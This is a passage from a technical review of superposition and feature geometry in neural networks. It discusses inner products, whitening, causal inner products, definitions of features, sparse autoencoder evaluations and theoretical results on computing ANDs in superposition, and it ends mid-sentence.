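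Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find the same gap between what researchers claim and how they support it. Writing an activation as a sum of scaled feature directions requires no inner product, and neither does reading a property with a linear probe. But the evidence often consists of cosines and lengths, which do require one. Yao, Li and Liu also prove that, in two or more dimensions, no fixed rule converts reading vectors into writing vectors consistently under all invertible maps, except the useless rule that sends every vector to zero. Researchers nevertheless compare a probe's weights with a steering vector by cosine, since both are lists of m numbers.

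### What the architecture fixes

RMSNorm divides each vector in the residual stream by its usual length, so the network depends on the usual inner product. The residual stream can still be rotated or uniformly rescaled without changing the model's output, but no other change of basis is allowed. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve angles, so feature directions that are orthogonal in one copy of the model are orthogonal in every equivalent copy.

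That makes the angle between two feature directions well defined, but the angle still does not measure interference. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same number, so how much one feature contributes to the reading of another still depends on V^T W.

Attention leaves much more freedom. The model computes queries and keys from the residual stream with separate matrices, and attention compares tokens through the inner product q · k of a query and a key. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse of the transpose of Λ, these products stay the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that no fixed inner product among queries, or among keys, gives the same values in every equivalent copy of the model. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, reduce this freedom but do not remove it. Normalising queries and keys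 would remove most of it, for the same reason as in the residual stream.

Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. Similarly, two features in the key space may overlap in only one of the copies.

An MLP hidden layer has a privileged basis, but that may not determine which inner product to use either. In a ReLU or gated layer, we can rescale each neuron separately and compensate in W_out. Doubling the first neuron turns the rotated pair (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) into (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), whose cosine is −0.6 instead of 0. The architecture fixes the axes here but leaves the angles between other directions free, whereas the residual stream has fixed angles and no fixed axes.

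### Using the covariance of activations

Where the architecture leaves the inner product open, we can compute one from the data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and use u^T Σ⁻¹ v as the inner product. This is equivalent to whitening, which multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in every direction. A copy of the network with activations Ah has the covariance AΣA^T, and

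(Au)^T (AΣA^T)⁻¹ (Av) = u^T Σ⁻¹ v

so every copy gives the same answer. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) notes that whitening removes uneven stretches and slants and leaves exactly the rotations free.

If there are as many features as dimensions, and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, whitening also makes their directions orthogonal. *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. For the pair at 60 degrees, each with variance 1, Σ⁻¹ sends (1, 0) to (1, −0.58), whose inner product with (0.5, 0.87) is zero.

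Whitening also improves the dimensionality measure D_i for uncorrelated features of equal variance. In whitened coordinates, the best linear way to read a feature is along its own direction, so D_i equals the R² of the best linear decoder. For the pair at 60 degrees, D_i rises from 4/5 to 1 for each feature. For the triangle, it stays at 2/3 because no linear decoder can do better.

With correlated features, the result is harder to interpret. Let C be the covariance matrix of the feature values. If n = m and the directions are independent, then Σ = WCW^T and the whitened Gram matrix is

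W^T (WCW^T)⁻¹ W = C⁻¹

In this case the angles depend on the text we used to estimate Σ, not on how the network arranged its features. Two features of equal variance with a correlation of 0.5 will appear 120 degrees apart in their plane, whatever their directions in the network.

Whitening can also change the geometry greatly. In Cain's digit network, the variances along the main axes ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, and equalising them takes a matrix with a condition number near 49. In the other network, a matrix with a condition number of 20 changed over a third of the nearest neighbours. Cain suggests whitened coordinates as a standard for reporting similarities. This would make results comparable, but it would not show that the network uses those angles.

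*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses an inner product derived from the activations to test whether units of representation can be told apart. If at most K units are active at once, the largest overlap between units must stay below 1/(2K − 1), or about 0.053 for K = 10. The coordinate axes of layers in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 scored poorly. Those axes are exactly orthogonal under the usual inner product and would pass for any K, so their low score depends on the change of inner product.

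### The causal inner product

A third approach bases the inner product on how the rest of the network uses the representation. The clearest case is the end of a language model, where each possible next token's score is the inner product of a vector λ for the text with a vector γ for the token. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose leaves all the scores unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes that the training objective does not favour any inner product, because it depends only on the resulting probabilities. The normalisation before this step rules out many such maps, but its learned gains can absorb some of them.

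Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product based on meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"), but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. An inner product is causal if separable concepts have orthogonal directions under it. This requirement leaves m numbers undetermined, and they say they have no principle for choosing them. They set all of them to 1 and assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. The inner product is then u^T Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, which amounts to whitening the token vectors.

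This inner product also relates reading vectors to writing vectors. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is a reading vector, because its inner product with λ gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Multiplying the average direction for gender by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a writing vector. Adding this vector to λ ideally changes only the gender of the next word.

In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found consistent directions for 26 of 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, though related concepts, such as different verb forms, often were not. After the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

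The last result also confirms the near-orthogonality, but it is less independent evidence than it looks. The scores are linear in λ, so the change in the odds of "King" against "king" is the causal inner product of the gender vector with the difference between those two tokens.

How much near-orthogonality proves is disputed. A later analysis by the same group also whitens the token vectors. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated that analysis in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, using concepts that should not have been orthogonal. The vectors for joy words were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar results, as did a matrix of random token vectors.

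If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal, as in the proof above, and any invented classification of the tokens would show the predicted geometry. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly orthogonal. Their typical cosine in m dimensions is 1/√m, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that only clearly smaller values would count as evidence.

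This objection weakens the evidence from near-zero inner products more than the evidence from the exceptions, because whitening alone does not explain why related concepts in Llama 2 had clearly non-zero inner products. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a method for finding features in token vectors produced no coherent features until the vectors were whitened, which also gives some support for whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero causal inner products between language concepts as a sign that the concepts are separable, but those values need to be compared with the random baseline first.

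Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers, which are the focus of most discussion of superposition. All three have since moved away from a single inner product even at the last layer. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two text vectors by how much their predicted probabilities differ. They call adding a probe's weights directly to an activation a type mismatch, because the weights are a reading vector. They instead add the probe to the average of the token vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and then find the text vector that produces the new average. In an example with Gemma 3 4B, this moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", whereas adding the probe directly also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to".

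For small changes to λ, this distance does correspond to an inner product, u^T G v, where G is the covariance of the token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. Those probabilities change with the text, so G does too. A direction that only distinguishes French words from each other has almost no length when the model assigns nearly all the probability to English words, and two directions can be orthogonal in one context and overlap in another.

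## What counts as a feature, and whether neurons return through it

Every measure of superposition so far starts from the feature directions in W, so researchers have to decide what the features are before measuring anything. This is easy in a toy model, because the researcher generates the data from a chosen number of features. A trained language model doesn't come with a list of features. Shi and colleagues point out that to apply their definition to a trained network, researchers must first hypothesize which properties the activations represent, and then estimate the feature directions.

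A linear probe can miss a representation if it is trained to find the wrong features. Martin Wattenberg and co-authors studied a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small neural network could read the state of each square from the activations, but a linear probe could not, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda reports that a linear probe works if it is trained to classify pieces as "my colour" or "my opponent's colour" instead of black or white. The model plays both sides, so which colour counts as "mine" depends on whose turn it is.

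### Three working definitions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature without fully committing to any of them.

The most permissive counts any function of the input. They doubt this one because some functions seem more fundamental than others. "Cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. The permissive definition would also make superposition trivial. Suppose a plane holds two features on separate axes, so that the activation is (f_1, f_2). If f_1 + f_2 counts as a third feature, we can write the same activation as

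(f_1, f_2) = f_1 (0.5, 0) + f_2 (−0.5, 1) + (f_1 + f_2) (0.5, 0)

These three directions overlap, and a linear decoder recovers all three values exactly. The plane therefore now meets both clauses of the overlap definition, although the network has not changed.

Another option is to count only properties that people can understand. But AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has recognised yet. Under this definition, the number of features in a layer would also grow whenever people learned a new concept.

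Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with a third definition in mind. A feature is a property that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curved edges qualify, because many vision models have neurons that respond to them. Researchers have seen some other properties only in polysemantic neurons, and Elhage and colleagues hope that a larger model would dedicate a neuron to each of these. They call this definition slightly circular but think it avoids the problems of the other two.

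Under the definition, each feature must get a neuron at some model size. That size can differ between features, so no single network has to give every feature a neuron. Elhage and colleagues expect even arbitrarily large models to keep many features in superposition, although any given feature should eventually get a neuron if features differ in importance. They admit that the definition is little help with features that we only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which are much more common than clear cases like curve detectors.

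### The privileged basis of an imagined network

One could object that this definition reintroduces neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe the input to their toy model as the activations of an idealised larger network in which each feature is perfectly aligned with a neuron. Counting the features in a residual stream would then mean counting the neurons of that imagined network, and "more features than dimensions" would mean that it has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

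The objection is right that the list of features has axes of its own. Rotating the layer's axes leaves the Gram matrix W^T W unchanged. But we can also rotate the list by replacing the feature values f with Rf and the directions W with WR^T. The activation stays the same, because (WR^T)(Rf) = Wf, but the Gram matrix becomes R W^T W R^T.

This can change whether a space is in superposition. Take the opposite pair in one dimension, h = f_1 − f_2, and rotate the list by 45 degrees:

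g_1 = (f_1 + f_2)/√2 and g_2 = (f_1 − f_2)/√2

Now h = 1.41 g_2, with no g_1 term. The dimension represents two overlapping features from the original list, but only one of the two features from the new list.

The imagined network needs a privileged basis as well as extra width. The architecture of a larger residual stream still would not privilege a basis, so no property would meaningfully have its own coordinate. The definition therefore relies on an activation function to align features with neurons, and on training to reach that alignment.

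Training does not always produce neurons that each represent a single feature. Chan's wider networks solved their task perfectly but still had polysemantic neurons. In another comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, however, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe a way of initialising and training toy models that gives each neuron a single feature, in some limits with no apparent loss of performance. Whether a large network dedicates a neuron to a property may therefore depend on its training as well as its size.

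The best reply to the objection is that we use the imagined neurons only to choose the list of features. Once we have the list, we can test the residual stream for superposition without referring to any neurons or preferred axes there. This answers the worry that superposition needs a privileged basis in the layer under study. It does not explain why we should list f_1 and f_2 rather than their sum and difference. For that we need a reason that does not depend on neurons, which the statistics of the feature values sometimes provide.

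### How sparsity singles out one list

Suppose that f_1 and f_2 are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(f_1² + f_2²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many inputs forms a round cloud with no visible axes. The rotated values g_1 and g_2 are also independent and normal with variance 1, so no amount of data could tell us which list is the right one. The same holds for n such features. The data can tell us about the space they span, but not about n individual features.

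Now suppose each feature is non-zero 1 percent of the time, when it is either +1 or −1. About 98 percent of inputs lie at the origin and almost all the rest lie on the two axes, so the axes are visible in the data. In the rotated list, an input with only f_1 active has non-zero values for both g_1 and g_2. These values are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is non-zero, the other almost always is too. The rotated list is also about half as sparse, with an average of 0.04 active features per input instead of 0.02.

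Kurtosis, the measure of rare large values used earlier, gives a way to find the original axes. Each sparse feature here has a kurtosis of 100. If we read along a direction at angle θ to the first axis, the kurtosis is

3 + 97 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The kurtosis is 100 along either axis and 51.5 halfway between them, so searching for the directions with the highest kurtosis recovers both features. If the features are normally distributed, the 97 becomes 0 and every direction has a kurtosis of 3.

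Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, works on this principle. Whitening the data leaves only a rotation unknown, and the sources' non-normality then determines that rotation. The classical theorem shows that the sources can be recovered, up to their order, signs and scales, if they are independent, at most one is normally distributed, and the mixture is invertible. Other kinds of non-normality would work besides sparsity.

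For such data, the imagined larger network is unnecessary, because the data determine the axes of the feature list regardless of the layer's own axes. Sparsity therefore helps define the features, as well as making interference tolerable.

The classical theorem does not apply to superposition, because there are more features than dimensions and the mixture is not invertible. Dictionary learning instead looks for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on each input. Shi and colleagues warn that accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify the directions, because different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Among the results they review, Chen and co-authors (2025) guarantee recovery for one kind of sparse autoencoder if the activations follow an assumed model. Cui and co-authors (2025) found that the best autoencoder solutions in their setting recover the true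 features only under strict sparsity conditions.

Elhage and colleagues note that a superposition of many sparse features also looks more normal as more features are mixed, because of the central limit theorem. If 100 independent features with a kurtosis of 100 contribute equally to one reading, that reading has a kurtosis of only 3.97, close to the normal distribution's 3.

Even when data is very sparse, the activations can fail to determine how many features there are. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features, each present 1 percent of the time, have the directions 1 and −1 in a one-dimensional space. The activation is then 1 on 0.99 percent of inputs, −1 on another 0.99 percent, and 0 on the rest. A single feature that takes positive and negative values with those probabilities would produce the same distribution of activations. The data can therefore be described as two features in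 superposition or as one feature without superposition. Most sparse autoencoders follow the convention that feature values are never negative, and under that convention there are two features.

The coloured shapes discussed earlier create a similar ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses three colours and three shapes. We can describe each input with six features, two of which are active, or with nine combinations such as "blue square", one of which is active.

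If the six simple features have orthogonal directions in six dimensions, there is no superposition. But if the nine colour-shape combinations are the features, the same representation meets both the dimension-count and the overlap definitions of superposition. There are nine features in six dimensions, and the direction for "blue square", which is the sum of those for "blue" and "square", overlaps with the direction for "blue circle". A decoder can read each combination exactly, for instance "blue square" as ReLU(blue + square − 1). Sparsity favours the nine combinations, while the independence of colour and shape is a reason to prefer the six simple features.

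### Counting with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a layer to estimate its features. From an activation a, it computes a list of values z = ReLU(W_enc a + b), known as latents. It then approximates a by a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. These directions are its dictionary. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

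where â is the approximation. The second term favours solutions in which few latents are active.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents doesn't measure the number of features. Leask and colleagues studied eight autoencoders trained on the same 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Counting latents as features would give that layer from one to 128 features per dimension, depending on the autoencoder.

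Some early results suggested that autoencoders could nevertheless reveal the right number of features. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge report that an autoencoder recovered artificial features almost perfectly. They tried to count the features by looking at the number of unused latents, by looking at the training loss, and by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. All three methods looked promising on artificial data, but their first results on a small language model were inconclusive.

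Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. In GPT-2, latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the reconstruction error. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed some information altogether. More similar latents tended to increase the error, because the combined autoencoder represented the same information twice.

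Larger dictionaries also split features. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger autoencoder. But larger dictionaries don't always yield simpler parts, so we can't just enlarge one until the splitting stops. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger autoencoders resembled several latents in smaller ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". When they trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's dictionary, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task and are unsure whether canonical features exist.

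The dictionary is not unique either, because a different random initialisation can produce a different one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, among others, on how strong this dependence is.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders find the right features when they have the right number of latents. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct target sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a close match for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input,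 recovered 99.9 percent. So the activations contained enough information to identify the features, but the other designs failed to use it.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore have the right number of latents and a reasonable reconstruction while most of its dictionary is wrong.

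Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some weights at random values or kept dictionary directions close to their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. High scores therefore cannot establish that a dictionary contains the model's own features, though these results do not prove that ordinary autoencoders find nothing real.

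### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that gives less weight to latents that the network rarely uses. They run many inputs through an autoencoder and add up each latent's activity. Latent i's share of the total is

p_i = (total activity of latent i) / (total activity of all latents)

From these shares they calculate the entropy H, the effective number of features F, and the number of effective features per dimension ψ:

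H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

F = e^H

ψ = F/m

F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy as the observed latents. If four latents have equal shares of the activity, H = ln 4 and F = 4. If one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, F falls to about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference, and say that a layer is in superposition when ψ is above 1.

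That interpretation is too strong, because independent features need as many orthogonal directions as there are features, however rarely each one is active. Bereska and colleagues mention a network with 1,000 interpretable features that might have only 50 effective ones. If its layer had 100 dimensions, ψ would be 0.5, indicating no superposition, even though the layer would represent ten features per dimension. The measure gives the least weight to rare features, which can share dimensions with the least interference.

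To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five dimensions. They calculated reference values for superposition from each model's weights, then tried to recover them using only autoencoders trained on its activations. The entropy measure's estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.94. The squared Frobenius norm, applied to the autoencoders' weights, gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per dimension, where the expected values were 1 to 4. The high correlation shows that the entropy measure ranks toy models well, but not that its absolute counts are right.

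Bereska and colleagues also checked whether F depends on dictionary size, using a small network with 64 hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty λ of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At λ = 0.01, F kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting, and at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same autoencoder settings.

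One such comparison supports the distinction between superposition and polysemantic neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages networks to spread each feature over several neurons, yet it reduced the effective number of features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this redundancy leaves room for fewer features.

The result for Pythia-70M, a language model, is less clear. For one MLP with about 21,000 active latents, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio implies about 500 neurons, but each of the model's MLP hidden layers has 2,048. The caption probably refers to the MLP's output, which has 512 coordinates, like the residual stream, but no neurons in the usual sense.

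Rotating the activations and the dictionary together leaves every latent's value unchanged, so F does not depend on the layer's axes. It changes with the list of features, however. In the example of coloured shapes, six equally common simple features give F = 6, and nine equally common combinations give F = 9. In six dimensions, ψ is 1 for the first list and 1.5 for the second.

### Features with more than one dimension

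So far each feature has had one direction, but some properties may need several. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Engels and co-authors in which the names of the days of the week form a cycle in the activations of a group of GPT-2 latents. We could treat the days as seven features or as one feature, "day of the week", whose value is a point on a circle.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane and only one is present at a time. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.62, so a decoder that subtracts 0.62 from each reading, applies a ReLU and divides by 0.38 recovers every day exactly. The days meet the overlap definition of superposition if we count them as seven features in two dimensions, but there is no superposition if we count them as one two-dimensional feature.

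To allow for both kinds of feature, we can let feature i need k_i dimensions and compare the total with the size of the space. The dimension-count definition then becomes

k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n > m

Five circles, each in its own plane, would exactly fill ten dimensions. If each circle had seven possible values, counting every value as a feature would give 35 features in those ten dimensions. The overlap definition needs a similar change, so that it compares the planes of different features and ignores the angles within each plane.

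The axes inside each plane remain arbitrary, because rotating them describes the same circle equally well. We can identify at most the plane, not two separate features within it. An autoencoder with one direction per latent cannot represent the circle as a single unit. If the property varies continuously, like the time of day, a larger dictionary can cover the circle with more latents, although the circle occupies only two dimensions.

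## Superposition in MLP hidden layers

In an MLP hidden layer, the neuron-count and dimension-count definitions always agree. But the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so how the layer can use its features also depends on the angles between their directions and the neuron axes. The counts and the Gram matrix don't include these angles.

### Orthogonal features at an angle to the neurons

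The rotated pair from the test cases, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), is harmless for a linear reader. Now suppose that f_1 and f_2 lie between 0 and 1, and that a ReLU acts on each coordinate before anything reads them. The two neurons then have the values

ReLU(0.71 f_1 − 0.71 f_2) and ReLU(0.71 f_1 + 0.71 f_2)

If f_1 is larger than f_2, the ReLU changes nothing and a decoder can still recover both features. If f_2 is larger, the first neuron is 0 and the activation depends only on the sum of the two features. For example, the feature values (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.6) both give the activation (0, 0.71), so no decoder can tell them apart. If the features lay along the neuron axes, the ReLU would leave both values unchanged.

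The layer therefore loses information about a pair that is in superposition only under the alignment usage.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether later layers could learn to make up for such a rotation. They took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining did not undo the damage, which grew with depth. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

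The symmetry test already showed that no choice of later weights can exactly compensate for a rotation on every input. In this experiment, training also did not produce weights that compensate closely on real images. This is evidence that the neuron axes matter to the network, but it is not evidence for or against superposition under any definition that counts features, because a rotation could cause this damage whether each neuron represented one feature or ten.

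### Toy models with a hidden ReLU

Elhage and colleagues also trained a variant of their toy model with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

We can no longer rotate W without changing the function, so its entries have a meaning. Each entry measures how strongly one feature drives one neuron.

Elhage and colleagues gave this network five neurons and trained it on ten features, each 25 percent less important than the one before. Networks this small were hard to train well, so for each one they show, they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, the neurons in the best networks went from representing one feature each to representing a few, and then more. Some networks contained both single-feature neurons and neurons that represented several features. Each feature was typically represented by a particular set of neurons,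 and the best network's pattern of weights stayed the same over whole ranges of sparsity.

A network that stores more than five features in these five neurons meets both counting definitions. The link between features and sets of neurons is a separate finding about alignment, which the main toy model could not have shown because it has no neurons.

But Elhage and colleagues distrust this variant. The network only has to reproduce its input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that, so training finds weights that avoid the ReLU's effect where possible. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them positive. A neuron with a bias of 5 computes ReLU(z + 5), which equals z + 5 as long as z stays above −5, and the output bias can cancel the constant. The neurons then behave linearly, so nothing pushes features to align with them. Removing the biases helps only when there are few features,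 because a network with many features can simulate a bias by averaging over them.

They therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6. Feature values now range from −1 to 1, and the network has separate weights for reading and writing, h = ReLU(W_1 x) and y = ReLU(W_2 h + b). With three features and six neurons, the trained network used one neuron for each feature's positive side and another for its negative side, as the formula suggests.

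The larger experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 20 percent less important than the one before. When features were dense, each neuron served a single feature, but when they were very sparse, the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve one feature each, while some of the other neurons were highly polysemantic.

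Many neurons in this mixed regime had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had found the same pattern in language models, where a neuron can look interpretable until one examines its weaker activations.

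The task also shows a weakness in identifying superposition by comparing the number of features with the number of neurons. Suppose the network computed the absolute values of 30 features with its 40 neurons. There would be fewer features than neurons, so the comparison would not indicate superposition. But each absolute value needs two neurons, so the network would need 60 neurons to avoid sharing any between features. We can fix the comparison by treating the positive and negative sides of each feature as separate features, which gives 60 features for 40 neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this would also make the network easier to analyse.

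Two features can share a neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2), which responds to positive x_1 and negative x_2, and sends its value to the outputs for both |x_1| and |x_2|. If x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0, both outputs receive 1, although |x_2| is 0. If x_1 is 0 and x_2 is −1, both again receive 1, so in each case the error in one output is as large as the correct value in the other.

The trained network used unequal weights. In Elhage and colleagues' example, the neuron computes ReLU(2x_1 − ½x_2) and sends its value to the first output with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2.

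| Input | Neuron | First output (should be \|x_1\|) | Second output (should be \|x_2\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x_1 = 0, x_2 = −1 | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

The true readings are still 1. The false reading of the first feature has fallen to ¼, and the false reading of the second has risen to 4. Another neuron, active when x_1 is positive, subtracts enough from the second output to make it negative, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. Elhage and colleagues call this asymmetric superposition. With only these two features it would save no neurons, since two neurons could handle the two sides separately. Any saving depends on the neurons also being used for other features.

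### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer stores a feature if a decoder can recover the feature's value from the layer's activation. It computes a new feature if its output represents a non-linear function of its input features, such as an absolute value.

Theorists often study computation using features that are either 1 (present) or 0 (absent), and the AND of two features, which is 1 only if both are present. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1). But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons.

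Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that far fewer neurons are enough when only a few features are present at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it is active only if at least two of its features are present. They read the AND of two features by averaging the values of all the neurons connected to both.

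Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 of them are connected to both A and B. If only A and B are present, all 100 have the value 1, so their average is 1. If A is present with another feature C, only the neurons also connected to C are active, which is about 10 of the 100, so the average is 0.1. If C and D are present without A or B, about one of the 100 is active, so the average is 0.01.

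None of these figures depends on the number of features. With 1,000 features, the 10,000 neurons give approximate answers for all 499,500 pairs, or about 50 pairs per neuron. Adding features makes it more likely that some pair gets an unlucky set of neurons, so the width has to grow, though only slowly, to prevent this.

Hänni and colleagues prove that if the number of features present has a fixed limit, a width that grows as a power of log n keeps every reading within ε of the true value. This assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, their theorem gives a width of about √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract instead gives n^(2/3), the rate in its theorem on deep circuits.) These results describe growth rather than practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of log n, which appears in the first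 result, is about 25 billion for a million features.

In a deep network, each layer takes the previous layer's slightly wrong readings as inputs, so errors can build up. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct these errors, which lets a network of width m emulate a sparse logical circuit about m^1.5 wide. They find weak evidence of such correction in GPT-2 Small, where slightly altering the activations barely changes the output.

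Another of their theorems shows that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable before any training. With enough inputs, the readable ANDs outnumber the neurons, so the layer satisfies the count definitions if we accept every readable property as a feature, even though nothing downstream uses the ANDs. Finding such a feature with a probe in a trained MLP therefore doesn't show that the network computes it for any purpose.

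*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower limit on the number of neurons in a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of n' ANDs, with the weights determining which list it computes. For networks that never make mistakes, the proof works by counting. A list of 1,000 distinct ANDs can be put in 1,000! orders, so the weights need to hold log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits, to specify one. If each weight holds one bit, a single m-by-m weight matrix holds m² bits, so m must be at least 93.

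In general, the weights need on the order of n' log n' bits, and a network with a constant number of such matrices needs on the order of √(n' log n') neurons. This gives the limit of about m²/log m computed features mentioned earlier. A longer argument extends this limit to networks that make some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only about √n' log n' neurons and makes no errors on sparse inputs. Adler and co-authors later found one of its techniques in small networks they had trained in the ordinary way.

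The layer of Hänni and colleagues provides roughly n²/2 ANDs with about √n neurons. This is consistent with the limit because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks differ. The layer always provides the same ANDs, and the reading vectors, which are not counted in the width, determine which AND goes to which output. Adler and Shavit count the bits needed to make that choice.

Both papers use the neuron-count definition. They specify how accurately a decoder must read each feature, so they also meet the recoverability clause of the overlap definition.

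### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Dan Braun and co-authors seemed to have a trained example. In a task they called compressed computation, they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse features. A network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083 per feature, after correcting for how often features are active. The trained network did better, apparently by computing all 100 functions with its 50 neurons.

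Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first presented at a 2025 workshop, traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up. The network held its 100 features as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection copied the input to the output. The directions were only nearly orthogonal, so the copy contained interference, which the neurons could reduce. Their actual task was therefore

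y = ReLU(x) + Mx

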